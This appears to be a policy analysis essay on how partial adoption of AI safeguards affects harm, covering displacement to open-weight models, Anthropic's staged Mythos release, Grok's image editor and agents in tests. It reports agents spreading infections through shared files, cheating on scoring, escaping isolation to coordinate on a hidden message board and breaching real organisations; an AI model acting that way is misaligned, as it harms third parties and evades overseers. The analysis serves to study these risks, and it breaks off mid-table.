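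*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked how infections spread in simulated workplaces and households. Each person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could affect one another only through files their users shared. In the larger simulations, an infection reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and passed through as many as eight assistants in a row. The researchers had tuned the attack to each AI model, and their main experiments relied on assistants being able to contact an outside service. Strict limits on outgoing connections would block that route, regardless of how well each assistant resisted the attack.

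Many agents can behave alike without contagion. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined agents that cheat by exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. The researchers planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, but some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. Being in a large team or seeing teammates fail might have prompted them. An operator that treated all the cheating as contagion would overestimate *R* and might cut connections when it should fix the scoring.

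*Behind the Prompt* (2026) comes closest to a measurement outside the laboratory. It studied 18,350 agents that discussed AI capabilities in online communities. The researchers estimated *R* as 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of these agents that had mentioned a given capability, and concluded that *R* was above 1 at all three levels of risk they studied.

That formula gives a value above 1 if even one agent mentions the capability, so the result is not evidence of contagion. The agents could all have learned of it from the same news story. The researchers also fitted exponential curves to the growth in mentions, which is a better check, but a common source could also produce rapid growth. An agent can also mention a dangerous tool without using it.

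Real agents coordinated an attack in July 2026, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Chassang estimates a reproduction number for it. Wu and colleagues note that the agents might have found their shared message board through common instructions or discovered it independently. Chassang thinks the agents probably spread ideas rather than copies of themselves, with successful agents persuading others to join them.

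Wang and Saxena list measuring *R* on real channels among the field's open problems. To estimate it, a deployer would need to record which agent read which message, what the agent did next and for how long. Without those records, the deployer can use the formulas to see whether a change makes an outbreak more likely, but not to conclude that 59% coverage is enough.

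## What does partial adoption achieve when harm does not spread?

Most AI harms, such as bad medical advice, fraud or help with building a weapon, don't pass from one system to another, so adoption has no herd immunity threshold. The effect of partial adoption depends instead on how the companies' separate efforts combine.

### Sum, weakest member or best effort

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) sets out three rules for how individual contributions determine the level of a public good, which is a benefit that people share whether or not they helped to provide it. Under the summation rule, a community gets the total of its members' contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it gets only the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule only the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The city's safety may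 depend on the builders' combined work on one wall, on the lowest point of a wall, where attackers can climb over, or on the highest of several walls.

Accidental harm follows the summation rule, as in the earlier example of ten companies. A safeguard against bad medical advice protects the customers of the company that adopts it, even if a competitor is careless.

Deliberate misuse can follow the weakest-link rule. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model that will answer, so precautions by nine developers may achieve little if a tenth doesn't take them.

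Attacks on widely used software come closest to the best-shot rule. If one developer's model finds a flaw first, a single repair can protect everyone, including the customers of companies that never looked for it. But people are safe only once they have the update. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports in its list of findings *Open-weight models* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the repairs.

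Hirshleifer found that communities fall short of the ideal least under the weakest-link rule, more under summation, and most under best-shot. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort decides the result, so nobody can rely on other people's effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments.

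This is encouraging only if every member cares about the result. In Varian's model, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection under the weakest-link rule. Suppose the chance of a disaster is *e*⁻ˣ, where *x* is either the developers' total effort or the weakest developer's effort, depending on the rule. A developer has reason to add effort until that chance falls to the cost of one more unit of effort divided by the developer's own loss in a disaster. Suppose this ratio is 0.05 for one developer, 0.1 for a second and 0.5 for a third, perhaps because strangers would bear most of the harm the third one causes. If efforts add up, the chance of disaster is 5%. If the weakest effort decides, it is 50% at best. New developers cannot improve on that 50%, and any who care less than the existing ones would raise it.

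### Where blocked misuse goes

Displacement is the movement of misuse from protected systems to unprotected ones. Suppose there is none, and a safeguard blocks 90% of misuse on systems that account for 90% of use. If misuse is proportional to use, the safeguard stops 81% of all attempts. Another 9% get past it and 10% happen on unprotected systems, so 19% of the harm remains.

If half of the blocked users move to an unprotected system of equal ability, 59.5% of the harm remains. If all of them move, 100% remains. With coverage *c*, efficacy *e* and a share *d* of blocked attempts that move, the remaining share is

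1 − *ce*(1 − *d*).

The table applies this formula to the same safeguard at different levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Harm left if nobody moves | If half move | If all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 77.5% | 100% |
| 90% | 19% | 59.5% | 100% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 55.5% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Accidental harm belongs in the "nobody moves" column, because a patient who gets bad advice wasn't looking for it. Determined misuse belongs in the last column, where raising coverage from 50% to 99% prevents no further harm and covering the final 1% removes most of it. Many criminals probably fall in between. A person trying a scam on impulse may give up after a few refusals, while an organised gang will look for another model.

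*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a developer could estimate who would give up because of the delay safeguards cause. Testers time how long it takes to get answers to harmful requests, and the developer compares the result with the time a beginner would be willing to spend. Suppose a harmful project needs 50 answers and, without safeguards, takes ten days at five answers a day. If getting round the safeguards adds 30 days, the project takes 40, which would put off anyone unwilling to spend more than a month.

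Their model covers a single AI assistant, so it leaves out users switching to another one. If the same beginner could set up an equally capable open-weight model in three days, the safeguards would add only three days to the project. A developer that tested only its own model would greatly overestimate how much protection its safeguards provide.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Unprotected systems are usually less capable than the best protected ones. If everyone in the example moved to a weaker system and did half as much harm with it, 59.5% of the harm would remain, the same share as when half of them moved to an equally capable system.

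That protection is temporary because the weaker systems improve. Open-weight models matter most, since users can remove their safeguards. Their lag behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, is a rough measure of how long the protection from the leading developers' safeguards lasts.

The UK's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking abilities in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found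 that GLM-5.2's hacking ability resembled that of a closed model released four months earlier, and its overall ability that of one released six months earlier.

| Source | Date | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
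| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These estimates use different tests, so the October 2026 figure doesn't show that the lag in hacking has grown since July. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 with its own tests, which suggests the lag had narrowed by mid-2026. But AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

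The true lag could be longer than the general estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would really be nearly eight months. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the two governments' institutes, also supports a longer lag. It found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

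The lag also varies by skill. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on a test of finding known security flaws but trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

With a six-month lag, the leaders' safeguards keep determined misusers from using the latest six months of progress, and they continue to do so as the leaders release newer models. But they can't withhold any particular ability forever. Once an open-weight model is good enough to write convincing fraudulent emails, a filter on a better model does little to stop a determined fraudster. Switching to an open-weight model may even save money. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

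### Preparing for models without safeguards

If the developer with the weakest safeguards determines how much misuse remains, one response is to make misuse less harmful whichever model people use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for this because some developers will release models without safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. The number of developers also rises as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the cost. Some countries may require safeguards while others don't, and thieves may steal a careful developer's model.

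Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways to adapt, using the example of a criminal who sends a company's staff fake emails tailored to each of them.

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder to attempt. The company could hide its employees' names and contact details.
- **Defence** makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to spot fake emails and let only a few people open its most sensitive files.
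- **Remedy** limits the damage from a successful attack. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful.

In the displacement example, a better filter prevents no harm if everyone moves to an unprotected system. But companies' defences work against every model, so if they stop half of all attacks, the remaining harm falls from 100% to 50%.

Adaptation also faces an adoption problem, since thousands of companies would have to train their staff and many may delay or refuse. It can also do little to remedy some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to safeguards. Their examples show what it could involve but do not establish which measures work best.

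### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Developers can also respond to weak safeguards elsewhere by restricting access to their own models. This delays defensive use as well as misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this trade-off for a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal an AI model or find a substitute. Opportunistic misusers take whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many small organisations that maintain software. If the developer withholds its AI model, adversaries and defenders each obtain an adequate substitute after a random delay. A group with an acquisition rate of *λ* per year waits 1/*λ* years on average. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about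 1.05 and 1.43 years.

Commey first shows that, when earlier access counts as more valuable, withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. If access loses value with delay at rate *ρ*, a group that finds substitutes at rate *λ* gets *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of the value of immediate access. With *ρ* = 0.35, adversaries get 73% of that value and defenders get 67%.

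A group that finds substitutes for the model at a yearly rate *λ* still lacks one after *t* years with probability *e*^(−*λt*), so release at that point adds this share of the model's usefulness. After one year, release adds 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. The order reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With yearly rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release after one year adds 82% for adversaries and 22% for defenders. Opportunists have few alternatives to the model, so release gives them nearly the full benefit in either case.

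Commey then asks when release would be better for society than control. Let *θ* be the net loss from release if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with permanent access. If *θ* is between 0 and 1, release is better once adversaries' rate exceeds

*λ** = *ρθ*/(1 − *θ*).

With *ρ* = 0.35 and *θ* = 0.75, the threshold is 1.05, so control is better only if adversaries need more than about 11 months on average to find substitutes. The threshold falls if each additional defender contributes more, provided release reaches enough defenders. There may also be no threshold, because severe opportunistic misuse can make control better, or large benefits from open access can make release better, regardless of how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

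Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before release in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and releasing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, releasing with safeguards was best in 33.4% of combinations and keeping control in 32.3%. The more useful result is that safeguards can be worthwhile even when experts can remove them, because they still deter some opportunists.

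Defenders can lose access to commercial models when they need them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Commey notes that nobody has estimated how often this happens. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and suggested that defenders keep a vetted model ready on their own systems for such emergencies.

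### How defenders can use a delay

The short lag has led some people to conclude that withholding is pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be reserved for benign users. The title refers to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first offered only to selected organisations. AISI sees the lag as a short period when defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

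Whether the window helps depends on how quickly they act. In Commey's model, early access gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. If defenders do so at a rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. The table assumes that adversaries need six months on average. This is close to some estimates of the open-weight lag, though a particular adversary could be faster or slower.

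| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | Two-week window | Six-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 26% | 32% |
| 6 months | 7% | 43% | 49% |
| 3 months | 14% | 63% | 67% |
| 1 month | 36% | 86% | 86% |

For defenders who need six months to install repairs, extending the window from six months to twelve raises the chance of success from 43% to 49%. Cutting the time they need to three months instead raises it to 63%. Funding help with installation may therefore achieve more than a longer wait.

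Open-weight developers can also give defenders time to prepare before release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to find and fix a few serious flaws, but most organisations would struggle to install new protection in that time.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a disagreement about whether attackers or defenders move faster. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is strongest when one team can make a repair for everyone, while Papadatos's is strongest when every hospital must install the protection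 itself.

Commey recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested repairs and the number of systems they protect. A fixed date could arrive before defenders have installed anything. But milestones don't slow adversaries down, so if a developer waits for the slowest defenders, its restriction may end up withholding the ability only from those defenders.

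## What has happened when controls on AI were loosened?

In 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders the kind of head start that Commey's model describes. It withheld an AI model with strong hacking abilities from the public while selected organisations repaired their software, then released a version with filters. A few months earlier, xAI had launched an image editor with few limits. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems during tests. These cases give some field evidence of what happens when developers loosen one control while other protections are incomplete.

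### Repairing software before a release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The company gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The plan was to make software somewhat less vulnerable by repairing flaws before lifting restrictions on access.

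Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what happens after the model finds a flaw. Security firms check that the flaw is real, though Anthropic reports some flaws without this check. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, then write a patch to fix it, which the software's users have to install.

A public dashboard tracks this work. Coopersmith (2026) copied its 22 May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) adds the number of flaws reviewers had confirmed by then. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

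| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic released the model's successor to the public on 9 June, 18 days after the May count. Between May and November, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, they would have patched about 58 more by the release, leaving roughly 90% of the flaws reported by 22 May without a known patch.

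Coverage among users was probably lower still, because they also had to install the patches. But some of the missing patches may not matter much. Most of the reports had skipped the outside check, so some of the flaws may not be real. Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

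Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that the dashboard listed 421 patches in late summer, while Anthropic's more detailed ledger listed 202. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust its data without releasing the details.

#### Why so few patches?

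In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic had missed some patches in its count, and maintainers were overloaded.

The 90-day period can't explain the November figures. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, they would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

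Overload is a better explanation than hesitancy. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports by November, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Organisations repairing their own code moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

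The backlog has grown because finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Anthropic reported an average of about 149 flaws a week, while maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. The true growth may be slightly larger, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

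### Replacing restricted access with filters

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

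Anthropic may have finished the work that week. In the month before the release, it had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards. But the published statements don't explain what changed between 2 and 9 June, and too little patching was done for that to have been the reason.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 has much stronger filters. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who finds a small gap in the filter is more likely to reach one of these harmless tasks than a dangerous one.

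Anthropic had therefore replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on what most people could do with it. While the filter works, the shortage of patches matters less. Suppose 90% of flaws have no patch and attackers could exploit all of them, but the filter stops 99% of their attempts. Then 0.9% of the potential harm remains. If the attackers can switch to an equally capable model without a filter, 90% remains.

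Much of the danger from slow patching may therefore come later. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If maintainers keep patching at the same pace, by June 2027 they will have patched about a quarter of the flaws in the November count.

This reasoning assumes that Mythos can do things other models can't, which Schneier on Security disputes, at least for finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos does have an advantage there. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. But Mozilla might also have searched harder the second time, and the figures come from Anthropic's account. If other models were nearly as good, restricting Mythos withheld less from attackers than Anthropic thought, and releasing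 Fable 5 added less danger.

#### The government suspends Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

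The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described this as the start of a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Officials were reacting to a weakness in the filter, not to unpatched software, although the episode looks like a government reopening too early and having to close again. Their order also took Mythos 5 away for at least two weeks from the partners who were using it to defend their systems.

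Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to find out how much the bypass had helped. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including older and smaller Claude models, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and the suspension prevented little harm. The comparison is useful because it takes into account what people could already do without the bypass. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its test covered only one bypass.

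Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment of the old safeguards makes it harder to see why the government had to suspend the models.

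Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Officials had no measure for Fable 5 comparable to an epidemic's reproduction number. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to draft a scale based on how far a bypass goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it.

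### Did attacks on software increase?

Publicly reported software flaws increased sharply after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June 2026, 21 major organisations added more than 3.5 times as many flaws of high or critical severity to CVE, the standard public catalogue, as in any month before the announcement (Epoch AI, 2026). Better AI models probably caused much of this rise, though more people may also have been looking for flaws. These figures count reported flaws rather than attacks, and reporting a flaw is usually a step towards repairing it.

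Data on attacks are more reassuring. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. That is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws from the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) also found one confirmed case of exploitation among 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing, which is too little data to show whether these flaws are more or less dangerous than others.

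VulnCheck also found that, among flaws attackers are known to have exploited, the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The drop is consistent with defenders finding flaws first, but many other things could have caused a change of this size.

These figures stop at the end of June, when the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so they can't show what happened after Anthropic widened access. They cover a period when the strongest models were still restricted, and even for that period they don't compare similar software under tight and loose controls.

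Rapid7, another security company, gave conflicting accounts of the second quarter of 2026. It reported in a press release that newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40% (Rapid7, 2026). On a research page, it reported that confirmed exploitation fell by 21% compared with a year earlier, from 45 flaws to 40, although that is a fall of 11% (Rapid7, 2026). Rapid7 may have counted different things in the two documents, but neither is enough to establish whether attacks increased.

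Project Glasswing might allow a better comparison. About 50 organisations got access in April and another 150 in June, so researchers could check whether the first group suffered fewer successful attacks than the second in between. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic chose the second group partly to add industries missing from the first. The organisations would also have to disclose attacks that many would prefer to keep private.

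#### Harm from hurried repairs

Patching can also cause harm. In November 2026 a series of outages hit American air travel, Microsoft Outlook and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to AI, arguing that organisations were under pressure to patch many newly discovered flaws at once and that their systems could not cope.

Only one outage so far fits his explanation. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was patching a flaw found largely with AI when one of its internal communications systems failed. Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The Federal Aviation Administration found that data had flooded its systems but had not identified the underlying cause.

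If Warner is right, part of the harm from powerful hacking models comes from the rush to protect against them. A longer period of restricted access would let organisations test each patch before installing it. One confirmed case is weak evidence for that policy, but it is a reason to count failed patches as well as successful attacks when measuring the harm.

### Grok's image editor

On 29 December 2025 xAI launched a feature that let people use its chatbot, Grok, to edit images on the social network X. Users asked it to undress people in photographs, and the trend spread quickly over the new year. Unlike Anthropic, xAI did not begin with a small group of vetted users. This was more a case of releasing a new ability without an effective control than of lifting an existing control.

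X also did not yet label AI content automatically, so viewers had no reliable way to tell an altered photograph from a real one.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, made the most detailed count. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (roughly 190 a minute), including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

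The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH took a sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million and used AI to help classify them. The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, and applied that percentage to the total. If the sample was random, chance would shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low.

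Classification mistakes could matter more than sampling error. If the software wrongly labelled many swimwear photographs as sexualised, for example, a larger sample would repeat the mistake. The CCDH also did not examine what users had typed. Its total of three million images therefore combines altered photographs of real people with images that Grok invented from a written description, and it doesn't show how many people were depicted without their consent.

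The Decoder also reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, a figure it attributes to both the *New York Times* and the CCDH. That is at least 200,000 a day, compared with about 273,000 a day in the broader estimate. The two figures are compatible, since the lower one covers only women, but they may not be independent.

#### The effect of the restrictions

On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Engadget objected that this turned the abuse into a premium feature. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. The UK's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had already called the situation disgusting and shameful, so political pressure probably influenced the decision.

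Requests had already peaked on 2 January, a week before the first restriction. *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) describes an analysis in which the company Peryton Intelligence counted 199,612 requests that day. Some users may have lost interest once the novelty wore off. As with Hong Kong's Omicron wave, the peak came before the main change in controls, which makes it hard to tell what the controls achieved.

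The CCDH's count can't show the effect of xAI's action, because it ends on 8 January, the day before xAI acted. To measure that effect, researchers would need to apply the same method to images made after 9 January and again to those made after 14 January. They would also need to check other image generators, since some users may have moved to them. Even then, a fall on Grok without a matching rise elsewhere could partly reflect waning interest.

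The timing shows how much harm can happen before a company reacts. The CCDH estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images before the first restriction. People may have saved or shared these images, and restricting the editor does not remove those copies. xAI could have avoided this delay by having the 14 January restriction in place at launch. It was evidently able to build the restriction, since it introduced it only about two weeks after the feature became public.

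### Tests that reached real systems

Developers often have to turn off some of a model's safeguards to test its hacking ability. If the model refuses to attack anything, they learn that the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them. With those safeguards off, developers rely on isolating the test from real systems.

This makes isolation much more important during a test than in ordinary use. Suppose filters stop 90% of harmful actions and isolation stops 99% of the rest. With both in place, 0.1% of harmful actions reach the outside world. Turning off the filters raises that to 1%, which may be an acceptable risk for learning what the model can do. But if isolation fails, 10% get through with the filters on and 100% with them off.

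In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then entered the systems that run Hugging Face. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

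The agents were meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but both barriers failed. They attacked a real company as part of trying to pass a test, which shows that an agent can cause harm without a criminal user.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check for similar problems in 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

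Isolation failed in different ways at the two companies. OpenAI had a closed environment, but its models found a way out. Anthropic's environments were misconfigured, so runs that should have been sealed off could reach the internet. In vaccine terms, OpenAI's problem was imperfect efficacy and Anthropic's was incomplete coverage. A stronger barrier would help with the first problem, but fixing the second requires checking that the existing barrier is in place before each test.

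#### How common are such incidents?

Three organisations in 141,006 runs is about one for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could expect several breaches. The rate is rough, because one breach could involve many runs and the incidents were probably concentrated in a few badly configured tests.

The known incidents are a minimum. Anthropic's earliest breach went undiscovered for about three months, until another company's accident prompted Anthropic to check. It has encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Until they do, a developer may report no incidents only because it has not looked for them.

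The breaches also don't show how often the same models would attack real systems in ordinary use. Hacking tests instruct models to break into things, and some of the models may have mistaken the real organisations for part of the exercise. The breaches can't show how much of the harm came from turning off safeguards either, because no one has compared them with identical runs that kept the safeguards on. A developer could safely make that comparison in a properly sealed simulation, with imitation companies as the targets.

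### More harm or longer controls?

The epidemic models predict that when uptake falls short, a government must accept either more harm or longer restrictions. Grok resulted in both, one after the other, as did the Hugging Face attack, which led OpenAI to pause some of its training. The documented downside of Anthropic's staged release has mostly been continued controls. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Fable 5's filter rejects many legitimate requests.

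This agreement with the models is weak evidence because the prediction is easy to satisfy. The Grok and testing cases attracted attention because harm had occurred. If a developer relaxes a filter and nothing bad follows, neither the developer nor journalists have much reason to publicize it. A collection of well-known cases will therefore make loosening controls look more dangerous than it usually is.

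A fairer test would start with the decision to loosen a control and track the outcome, good or bad. Fable 5's return on 1 July would suit this test well, since most reported flaws still had no known patch. If attacks on the affected software stay level through the second half of 2026, that would count against the prediction, or suggest that the filters made up for the missing patches. If attacks rise, researchers would still have to rule out other models as the cause.

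The models' more distinctive prediction, which none of the cases tests, is that harm can rise suddenly once protection falls below a threshold. Copying clearly played some part on X, where users saw what Grok could do and tried it themselves, and among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But nobody has measured how many further requests each request led to, or how many further agents each recruited agent brought in. The simpler rule, in which each gap in protection adds its own share of harm, could explain the same events.

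In all three cases, the companies could tighten controls again because the models ran on systems they controlled. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within days, and xAI could change what Grok would do for every user at once. A developer could not do this after releasing a model's weights openly, so quick reversals in these cases are no guide to the risk of an open-weight release.

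## What has raised uptake?

Relaxing a control is safer when other protections are already in place, so it helps to know what persuades organisations to adopt them sooner. The best-measured cases come from outside AI. COVID certificates raised vaccination in several countries, and free website certificates helped encryption spread across the web. AI now has its own laws and agreements, but there is much less evidence about their effects.

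### COVID certificates

In 2021 several governments began to require proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test from people entering places such as restaurants. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer estimated the effect on vaccine uptake in six countries (University of Oxford, *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage*, 2021). They used data from similar countries without such a rule to model how many doses each country would have given without one. They compared that number with the doses it actually gave, from 20 days before the rule began until 40 days after.

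Israel gave about 243,000 extra doses per million people, France 128,000, Italy 66,000 and Switzerland 65,000. Germany and Denmark showed no significant increase. The French figure is roughly 13 doses per 100 people, but fewer than 13 in 100 may have been newly vaccinated because some took two doses. About 44% of France's extra doses came before the certificate was compulsory, so people were already responding to the announcement.

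The increase was largest among people under 30, or under 20 when the rule covered only nightclubs and large events. This suggests that certificates worked mainly by overcoming complacency. A 19-year-old who doesn't fear the disease may still want to go to a nightclub. Certificates could do less to raise uptake in Denmark, where vaccines were in short supply. Rüttenauer thought that people who distrust the authorities might respond better to targeted vaccination drives and discussion in their communities.

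*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2022) projected how many first doses would have been given if the government had never announced certificates. Its model assumes that some people take up a new product independently and others follow as it becomes common.

| Country | First-dose coverage at announcement | Coverage at end of 2021 | Estimate without certificates | Difference, in percentage points |
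|---|---|---|---|---|
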